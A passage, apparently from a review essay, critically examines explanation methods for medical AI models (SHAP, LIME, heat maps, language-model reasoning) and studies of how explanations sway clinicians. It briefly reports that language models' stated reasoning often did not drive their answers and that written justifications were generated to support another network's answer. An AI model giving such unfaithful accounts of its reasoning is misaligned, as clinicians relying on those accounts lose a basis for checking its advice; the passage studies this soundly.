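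The proposed "explanation card" shows the range of effects found by varying the input, so a doctor can see when the plot is misleading. However, the region on one sample card covered men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, a loose definition of similar patients. The card also checks only the 50 neighbours, whereas the theorem requires stability for every possible patient in the region.

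### Attributions and changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can be no better than guessing at showing how a model's score responds to a changed input. Their theorem covers every method that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, has two properties. The attributions add up to the right total, and if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

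The proof relies on the same properties that make the method attractive. Suppose a model depends only on lactate and gives a risk of 0.50 at the patient's value of 4 and 0.10 at the reference value of 1. Lactate's attribution must then be 0.40, the difference between the two risks. At a lactate of 5, the risk might rise to 0.60 in one such model and fall to 0.40 in another. Both models have identical attributions, so nobody can use them to tell the models apart.

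When the attribution is averaged over a whole reference group, the construction leaves the model unchanged near the patient and changes it further away until the average produces any chosen attribution. This requires only that some reference patients lie outside the neighbourhood and that the model type is flexible enough to allow the change. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, as for a diagnostic test. Across all the models that the user can't rule out, the worst-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity can't add up to more than 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

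The theorem concerns the worst case, but attributions can also be unreliable on average, even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues studied curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, and found conditions under which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

### Correlated inputs

The result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires flexible models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving one number per input can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. The paper proposes giving one number to a group instead. In the example network, raised lactate and low blood pressure would share a single attribution of 0.60, which is exactly how far the risk falls if both become normal. However, the reader no longer learns what either finding does alone.

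Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of correlated inputs can't at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. Suppose two equally good networks differ only in that one relies on haemoglobin and the other on haematocrit. A faithful ranking puts a different input first for each network, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, so the only way to avoid the conflict is to rank the two inputs as tied.

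Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. That suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter in general, but a hospital needs to know what its own network does, and averaging over other models could hide that network's reliance on haematocrit.

### Do clinical networks behave this badly?

These theorems describe what a reader can't infer from an explanation without knowing more about the model. A hospital can get that knowledge by running the network on many patients. The surrogates in the stroke study matched its neural networks well, so those networks were fairly close to written formulas, at least for patients like the ones tested. The theorems don't rule out good explanations for such networks, but they imply that evidence of a network's simplicity has to come from outside the explanation.

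Some of the assumptions also fit clinical tables poorly. The proof for SHAP assumes measurements so fine that two patients almost never share an exact value, which is false for yes/no findings. In the example network, the attributions relative to a patient with no findings add up to 0.65. Anyone who knows that the explained patient's risk is 0.70 can work out that a patient with no findings has a risk of 0.05, so the attributions do give a little information about another patient.

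Images may be closer to the worst case. Günther and colleagues cite findings that gradients are often noisy in ordinary image networks but often easier to interpret in networks trained to resist small disturbances. They also cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so developers could train networks for low curvature to make their gradients informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained networks, though not with clinical data. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit, and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each dataset. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. The results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little different from guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients,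 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as an input, so they don't show how well explanations based on patches would do.

A simple model doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested explanation methods on a directly readable model, where the true importance of each input was known. KernelSHAP's ranking came closer to the true ranking as the number of samples grew. LIME's ranking did not, and its top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten. This may be partly because LIME divides measurements into ranges, which causes a distortion that more samples don't remove.

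None of these failures requires bad intent, but a developer can also build a model whose explanations hide an input that it uses.

### Asking the model directly

Running the model can answer a narrower question directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs that takes. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, a change that large can't be confined to a single point, so random tries will probably find it. With n runs, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

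$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A hospital can manage that with a small network on its own computer, but possibly not with a vendor's model that has limits on use. The calculation also depends on L, which hospitals rarely know, and a steeper network needs more runs.

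LIME and KernelSHAP face a similar limit. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each run of the model as a message that carries limited information about which inputs matter. If the runs together carry too little, no method can reliably identify those inputs.

This is a particular problem for fine image patches. If five of 50 patches matter, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five, and picking out the right one takes 21 bits of information. If every patch is cut into four, 20 of 200 matter, and picking out the right set takes about 90 bits. The number of runs required is less certain, because Karakaya and Ercetin treat whatever a linear formula misses as random noise. They describe this as a worst-case assumption, so a real network's answers may carry more information than they calculate.

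Their experiments also showed a middle range where the runs carried enough information but the standard fitting methods behind LIME and KernelSHAP still picked the wrong inputs. Better fitting could help there without more runs of the model.

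## Uses with patient records and bedside monitoring

Researchers explain models of patient records mainly to show a clinician why an alarm sounded, to check a model before use, or to look for risk factors. The model being explained is more often a set of boosted trees or a logistic regression than a deep network. Researchers usually explain it with SHAP, whose version for trees, TreeSHAP, does not fit a surrogate model.

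### A warning of low blood oxygen

During general anaesthesia, a patient's blood oxygen can fall dangerously low within minutes, a condition called hypoxaemia. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) built Prescience, a system to warn of hypoxaemia, and described it in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. Prescience works in real time using data from standard operating-room sensors, according to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*.

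The original model was a set of boosted trees, not a deep network. The team trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations to estimate the risk of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes. Next to the estimate, attributions based on Shapley values showed the anaesthetist which inputs, such as the patient's weight or a ventilator reading, raised or lowered the risk.

Five anaesthetists then judged the risk in replayed records of past operations, and were more accurate with Prescience than without it. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience. This estimate is based on recorded cases, not live surgery.

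The test also can't show whether the explanations helped. The anaesthetists saw either both the risk estimate and the reasons for it or neither, so the estimate alone might have produced the whole improvement. A third condition showing only the risk estimate would have separated their effects. Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in children, again with past records, in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*.

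### Explanations in routine use

Few systems in daily hospital use show explanations like these. COMPOSER, the sepsis network in San Diego, is an exception, since each of its alerts lists the top reasons for it. Boussina and colleagues found that in-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower after its launch than the earlier trend predicted. As with Prescience, staff received the alerts and the reasons together, so the study does not show how much the reasons contributed.

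The Hypotension Prediction Index warns of low blood pressure during surgery without giving clinicians reasons they can check. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that many centres use it daily although its manufacturer has not disclosed the algorithm. Good evidence nonetheless supports the index. In a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues, patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the warning system and 32.7 minutes with standard care.

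Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the Bispectral Index, which turns brain-wave readings into a score for depth of anaesthesia. Trials persuaded doctors to use it, although its calculation is secret. Because of that secrecy, doctors had to learn from experience that ketamine makes the score misleadingly high. I doubt that a list of top inputs would have warned them, though. Somebody still had to test the monitor on patients given ketamine, which can be done without explaining how it produces the score.

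Other prediction tools have reached the web but not routine care. One, developed on 239,267 operations at seven Korean hospitals, predicts kidney injury after surgery but gives no explanation for the individual patient. Wang and colleagues rate clinical integration as low or very low in nine of ten areas of anaesthesia and related care. The exception is ultrasound guidance for nerve blocks, where the makers of commercial products have published little about how those products explain their output. In 2026, explanations of models built on patient records still appear mainly in papers.

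### Checking an intensive care network

*ISeeU* shows how developers can use attributions to inspect a deep network before anyone relies on it. Its convolutional network predicts death from 22 inputs from the first 48 hours of intensive care, including blood pressure, coma scores, laboratory results and age. The network detects patterns lasting three, six or twelve hours. The developers used records of 22,413 patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died, and the network's AUROC was 0.87.

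The explanation comes from DeepLIFT, which, like DeepSHAP, passes attributions back through the network's layers. Here it uses the average patient as its reference input. DeepLIFT needs no surrogate model, which the developers present as an advantage over the boosted trees that Che and colleagues trained to imitate deep networks.

In one worked example, the network's output was 0.58 for a 20-year-old who died. Abnormal coma scores contributed most towards a prediction of death, and the patient's youth contributed most against it. Both contributions make medical sense, which shows that the explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the network.

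Other parts of the explanation were harder to interpret. The network receives fixed facts, such as whether the patient came from surgery, once for each of the 48 hours. DeepLIFT gave the same fact different contributions at different hours, sometimes with opposite signs. The developers suggest that the network may have learned interactions between inputs, but a doctor cannot use an explanation in which the same operation counts in the patient's favour at one hour and against them at another.

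Over 90% of the hourly values for white cells, sodium and bicarbonate were missing, and the developers mostly filled them in from other hours. An hourly display can therefore mark a blood result as important for an hour when nobody took blood.

The output of 0.58 may also overstate the risk of death. During training, the developers gave each death ten times the weight of a survival, which tends to multiply the predicted odds by about ten. If it did so here, 0.58 corresponds to a real risk of about 12%, only slightly above average. The attributions would then be explaining a score that looks alarming mainly because of this weighting.

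The paper reports no test of the display with clinicians. A check like this can still catch a gross fault, such as a network that relies on an administrative code, and is needed even when accuracy is high. Wang and colleagues cite work by Stenwig and colleagues, who compared several models of intensive care mortality and found that the effects of individual inputs often conflicted with medical theory.

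### Two explanations of one diabetes model

Two explanation methods may produce different explanations of the same model. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, found little agreement between methods. They merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a US telephone survey. Their original model was a combination of three tree ensembles rather than a deep network, and had an AUROC of 0.85.

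They ranked its 12 inputs by SHAP, by LIME over 150 test patients, and by permutation importance, which measures how much performance drops when one input's values are shuffled among patients. The table shows the six inputs that SHAP ranked highest.

| Input | SHAP rank | LIME rank | Permutation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (survey answer) | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Body mass index | 2 | 6 | 1 |
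| High cholesterol | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Age | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar) | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Blood glucose | 6 | 3 | 11 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.11 as the highest rank correlation between any two methods, but its abstract gives 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. The printed ranks for all 12 inputs yield 0.11 for SHAP and LIME, −0.45 for SHAP and permutation, and −0.30 for LIME and permutation. The published p-values also fit these figures, so 0.11 is probably right. With only 12 inputs, a correlation has to exceed 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out moderate agreement between the methods.

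The survey included no blood tests, so Kishore and Navaneethan assigned every respondent the same median HbA1c and glucose. This made two measurements that doctors use to diagnose diabetes constant in about 72% of the records. Shuffling a column of mostly identical values changes little, which helps explain why permutation ranked them so low. Blood pressure appeared as two separate inputs, a survey answer and a clinical diagnosis, and each was constant in all records from the other source.

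SHAP and LIME may not have explained the same model. For patients without blood tests, the proposed software runs SHAP on only one of the three ensembles, a random forest, although the prediction combines all three. The forest's score has a coefficient of −1.05 in the combining formula, so a higher score lowers the final prediction if the other two scores stay the same. A feature's SHAP value for the forest can therefore have the wrong sign for the risk that the clinician sees.

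### Why a heart failure study found agreement

By contrast, in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026), SHAP and LIME gave the same top three inputs in the same order: ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), diabetes and age. With 15 inputs, two random rankings would match like this about once in 2,730 tries.

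In the diabetes study, SHAP's top three features were blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol, while LIME's were HbA1c, age and glucose. The same top-three test therefore found no overlap, so the choice of measure does not explain the contrast.

The original model better explains why SHAP and LIME agreed in the heart failure study. It was a logistic regression on 2,169 patients, and its 15 coefficients show how it works without a post hoc explanation. Li calculated SHAP values directly from those coefficients, multiplying each one by how far the patient's value for that input was from the average. LIME fits a linear formula, so it should rank the inputs in roughly the same order when the model is linear on the log-odds scale. Most of the inputs were also only weakly correlated, which left the two methods little room to divide credit differently. Agreement under these conditions is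 a reasonable check that the software works, but it is poor evidence that SHAP and LIME would agree about a deep network.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations for five types of model, none of them deep networks, trained on data from 615 people. The two methods agreed least for the logistic regression, where their lists of the top five inputs had an average of 2.5 in common, and most for the random forest, where they had 4.0. Two random choices of five from the 12 inputs would share about 2.1 on average.

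Alalawi compared SHAP values averaged over 50 patients and all disease stages with LIME explanations of one patient per stage. The main reasons for one patient's score can differ from the average even when both methods are perfectly faithful. A fair comparison would use both methods to explain the same patients' scores on the same scale, and would repeat LIME to see how often its explanations change between runs.

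### How practitioners choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named conflicts between explanations "the disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a conflict and based their measures on the answers, such as whether two methods give the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. They then compared six explanation methods on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs, and found frequent disagreement.

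In one study, data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Some chose the method whose theory they thought sounder, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. The study found no principled procedure in common use for making this choice. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model, so a doctor may discard the explanation that reveals a fault. If the explanations conflict about one input, changing that input and running the model again is safer, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

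### When attributions become "risk factors"

Researchers often go further and read attributions as discoveries about disease. Wang and colleagues consider work by Li and colleagues (2024; not the Li of the heart failure study) the most developed example in their field. The original model, a set of boosted trees, used records of 10,284 surgical patients aged 65 or over, including ventilator readings. It predicted lung complications after surgery with an AUROC of 0.88. SHAP ranked three ventilation measures (compliance, driving pressure and mechanical power) highest among the inputs that Wang and colleagues call modifiable. Anaesthetists, the intended users, can enter a patient's data into a web version with 20 inputs.

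Wang and colleagues describe the three measures as under the anaesthetist's direct control, while warning that only prospective studies can show causes. The first part of that overreaches. Compliance measures how easily the lungs and chest wall stretch, and it is largely a property of the patient. It also determines the driving pressure, the rise in pressure needed to deliver a breath:

$$\text{driving pressure} = \frac{\text{volume of one breath}}{\text{compliance}}$$

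A patient with a lung compliance of 50 ml per cmH₂O needs a driving pressure of 10 cmH₂O for a 500 ml breath. A patient with stiffer lungs and a compliance of 25 ml per cmH₂O needs 20 cmH₂O. If the anaesthetist halves the second patient's breaths to 250 ml, the driving pressure falls to 10 cmH₂O and the model may lower its prediction, even though the lungs are as stiff as before. Gentler ventilation may well protect them, but a trial has to establish that, because driving pressure would get a high attribution even if it were only a sign of stiff lungs.

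The three measures also overlap, because mechanical power, the energy the ventilator delivers each minute, depends on the volume and pressure of each breath. As with haemoglobin and haematocrit, an equally accurate model could rely mostly on a different one, so the ranking of the three is weak guidance on which to change first.

Inputs that record treatment are riskier still. In a study of 20,309 operations by Katsin and colleagues, the dose of the anaesthetic propofol was among the main predictors of low blood pressure at the start of anaesthesia. Anaesthetists commonly give frail patients less propofol, so a model trained on such records could learn to associate low doses with low blood pressure. A faithful attribution would then show a small dose raising the predicted risk, and a doctor who took this as advice might give a frail patient a larger dose.

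Sometimes an attribution does match a known treatment effect. In another model that Wang and colleagues review, SHAP linked the drug dexamethasone to a lower risk of nausea after surgery. They find this reassuring, and it is some evidence that the model learned a real pattern. But doctors already knew that the drug prevents nausea, and the attribution alone could not have shown this.

The heart failure study moves more openly from input rankings to clinical advice. Li advises clinicians to focus on managing diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function because these inputs ranked highly. The advice is sensible, but the analysis does not support it. The data came from a public website that does not disclose how patients were labelled "high risk". If the labels were based on ejection fraction, the SHAP ranking only reflects the labelling rule.

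Li also treats a SHAP value of 2 as a 7.4-fold increase in the probability of heart failure, when it is a 7.4-fold increase in the odds. Starting from the average risk of 35% in these data, the risk would rise to about 80%, or 2.3 times the average.

Counterfactuals can mislead in the same way. In the hepatitis study, Alalawi asked what would change one patient's prediction from cirrhosis to healthy. One counterfactual raised albumin and bilirubin by more than two standard deviations each. The rise in albumin would fit recovery, but high bilirubin is a classic sign of a failing liver.

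### How often studies explain and test

Recent reviews differ widely on how common explanations are, largely because they count different kinds of study. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reports an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies of kidney disease. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reports such methods in 22 of 65 studies, with SHAP in 21 and LIME in one.

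*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that, among studies of depression detection, 70% used SHAP as their main tool, 15% used LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. As its title indicates, the review focused on explainable models, so the high combined share using SHAP or LIME is little evidence of how common these tools are in the field as a whole.

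SHAP's lead over LIME is probably due partly to speed as well as theory. In the hepatitis study, TreeSHAP explained 50 patients in under 0.4 seconds, whereas LIME took about 0.07 seconds per patient, or 3.5 seconds for 50. KernelSHAP took 102 seconds for one model that was not tree-based, and deep networks can't use TreeSHAP either. Wang and colleagues suggest that LIME's instability has also discouraged researchers from using it.

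Few explanations have been tested clinically. Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial showing that adding explanations to a prediction model improved outcomes for surgical patients. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Gynecological Cancers* (2025) notes that few studies in its field have tested whether explanations improve clinicians' trust, accuracy or efficiency. Papers still claim that explanations have clinical value. For example, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool* (2026), whose model predicts deaths among older patients with low blood oxygen after surgery, concludes that SHAP made the model more clinically relevant.

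Many of these models have bigger problems than explanation. Suleiman and colleagues judged the evaluation to be at high risk of bias in 164 of the 169 kidney studies, and only 12 studies had checked whether the predicted risks matched how often the outcome occurred. In 122 of the studies, the models detected or classified disease that patients already had. An attribution may faithfully describe how such a model recognises kidney disease, but it is of little use to a doctor who wants to know which healthy patients will develop the disease.

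## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

In the hypoxaemia study, anaesthetists saw the predicted risk and its explanation together, so the study could not separate their effects. Other researchers have compared a model's advice with and without an explanation. An explanation can make doctors trust the model more, follow its advice more often or decide correctly more often, and any one of these can happen without the others.

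### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, both in the cases the model gets right and in those it gets wrong. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept every recommendation, the doctor's overall accuracy rises to 80%. But in the 20 cases the model gets wrong, the doctor's accuracy falls from 70% to zero. Overall accuracy doesn't show that fall, and a study that uses only correct advice can't detect it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a trial in which all the diagnostic advice was correct.

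*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust, reliance and performance separately. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a deep network's estimate, then with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with examples from the training data. It was built into the network, so it was not a surrogate model.

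The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate when clinicians follow the model where it is more accurate than they are and ignore it where it is less accurate. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was also not a significant difference. Clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not.

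Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would find them helpful.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure

A 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine compared three displays among 63 clinicians: a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation. A SHAP plot shows how much each input contributed to the model's result, but it doesn't give clinicians a surrogate model to test on changed inputs.

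The main measure of acceptance was the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The study measured how far clinicians followed the advice on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). It also used questionnaires to measure trust, satisfaction with the explanation and usability.

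| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior doctors (faculty) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust, senior doctors | 24.6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Satisfaction, senior doctors | 15.9 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Usability out of 100, all clinicians | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

None of these measures shows whether the doctors' decisions were correct. Senior doctors gave the result alone the least weight, but with the fullest explanation they gave it as much weight as the residents did. The added weight helps patients only if the model is more accurate than the doctor. If a senior doctor's first estimate were exactly right and the model's were 3 units too high, then at the average weights the doctor's final estimate would be about 1 unit too high with the result alone and 2.2 units too high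 with the fullest explanation.

The clinicians also rated the system as less inconsistent when it came with explanations, although explanations do not make a model's predictions more consistent. The clinical interpretation raised acceptance further but did not make the attributions more faithful.

Interviews give some idea of why clinicians like these plots. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular staff interviewed supported SHAP. One approved because the top input was the blood test they would have guessed, so they were judging plausibility. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value is. Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians, who cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on.

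Clinicians' confidence does not reliably indicate their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that written explanations with marked image regions raised trust and confidence compared with AI without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better accuracy too. But in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident with an interpretable assistant without becoming significantly more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

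### Heat maps for a biased model

Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

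Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations. These explanations were heat maps rather than surrogate models, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

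| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to 73.0%, the clinicians' accuracy without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw heat maps (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with the heat maps recovering over half of the lost accuracy, but it isn't good evidence that they recovered any.

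In this case the explanation revealed the flaw in the model, but to use it a clinician had to notice that the bright area lay over bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount the prediction. Clinicians would have been even less likely to detect the flaw from an unfaithful map centred on the lung.

Explanations also added little when the model was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review that rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad counts as a surrogate only in the loose sense used by Han and colleagues.

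### Skin diagnosis by lay people

The largest recent study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Xu and colleagues asked lay people to judge whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without help from a deep network that was right on ten of them. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four displays. One showed only the network's prediction, and each of the others added one type of explanation, which was a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. None of these explanations came from a surrogate model. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the written explanations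 to support the network's answer, so they did not necessarily reflect how the network had reached it.

| Display | Change in accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation looks best overall only because the network was right on 83% of the images. Compared with showing only the prediction, it raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the network was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the network was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate network, the written explanation would lose its advantage over the prediction alone once the network's accuracy fell below about 58%. Below about 60%, all four displays would leave people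 less accurate than they were without the network.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the network was right, lay people given poor written explanations did 12 points better than those given poor heat maps and 9 points better than those given poor similar images. Evidently, quality was not why they followed written explanations. The ratings measured how plausible an explanation seemed to an expert, so even a highly rated one could be unfaithful to the network.

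### The same test with physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph without a patient history, and could enter up to three diagnoses. Their first answer was right for 11.5% of images without AI, and a second deep network raised this by 21.5 points. A prediction without an explanation helped most and written explanations helped least, by 17.7 points, but the 8.1-point difference between the two was not significant.

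Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the physicians resisted the errors. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the physicians were right on only 11.5% of images, so they had very little accuracy to lose, while the lay people started at 69.7%. A physician who switched from their own wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one from the network would show no change in accuracy.

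To separate expertise from difficulty, the team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images the network got right. This label has the same weakness, because a physician who ignored the network and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would still have a 78% chance of missing both images the network got wrong. Better diagnosticians will look less deferential even if they follow the network just as often.

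Presentation order also mattered, though less clearly. Half the participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first and then reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest users should commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers one.

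### Written reasoning in radiology

In April 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw no surrogate model but received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

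| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed advice, diagnosis and explanation both right | Followed advice, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice as often with the reasoning as with an answer alone.

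Another result counts against that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was also right. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, errors in the reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

The reasoning group beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 points, but it also received better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could account for up to about 5 of those points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. In a different analysis, which adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the reasoning group still did better. The restricted comparison leaves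 out the cases where the format could matter most, so it remains unclear from these two analyses whether the reasoning itself helped.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, trained doctors handled wrong advice about as well with written reasoning as with a bare answer, so the studies disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest. They differ more on overall benefit, with reasoning 7.2 points better than a bare answer for radiologists and 8.1 points worse for primary care physicians. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so chance may explain some of this difference.

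Expertise and task probably explain more, but the studies can't separate their effects. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and were working in their own field. The primary care physicians averaged six years and were naming skin diseases that many of them would normally refer to a specialist. A radiologist could also check a written argument against the case description, whereas physicians in the skin study had only a photograph.

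Another difference is that GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis in the radiology study, while GPT-4V justified another network's in the skin study. GPT-4's explanations could still have been unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that even anatomy, the most faithful type of evidence cited by clinical language models, had driven their answers only 31.8% of the time.

The order in which doctors see the AI's suggestion and make their own diagnosis is the hardest factor to assess. The radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, so we don't know what those with AI would have answered without it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions helped doctors more than late ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the recommendation to let doctors decide first, because early suggestions have more influence whether they are right or wrong.

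Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed findings. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, and even in those, clinicians sometimes over-relied on the AI.

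### A surrogate for insulin doses

Very few of these experiments show clinicians a surrogate. One that does is He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. A deep network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a linear surrogate explains each dose. The surrogate resembles KernelSHAP but has coefficients for pairs of inputs as well as single ones. In simplified form, the fit minimises

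$$\sum_m \pi_m\,\ell\big(\alpha\cdot x_m,\; y_m\big) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, C_k(\alpha)$$

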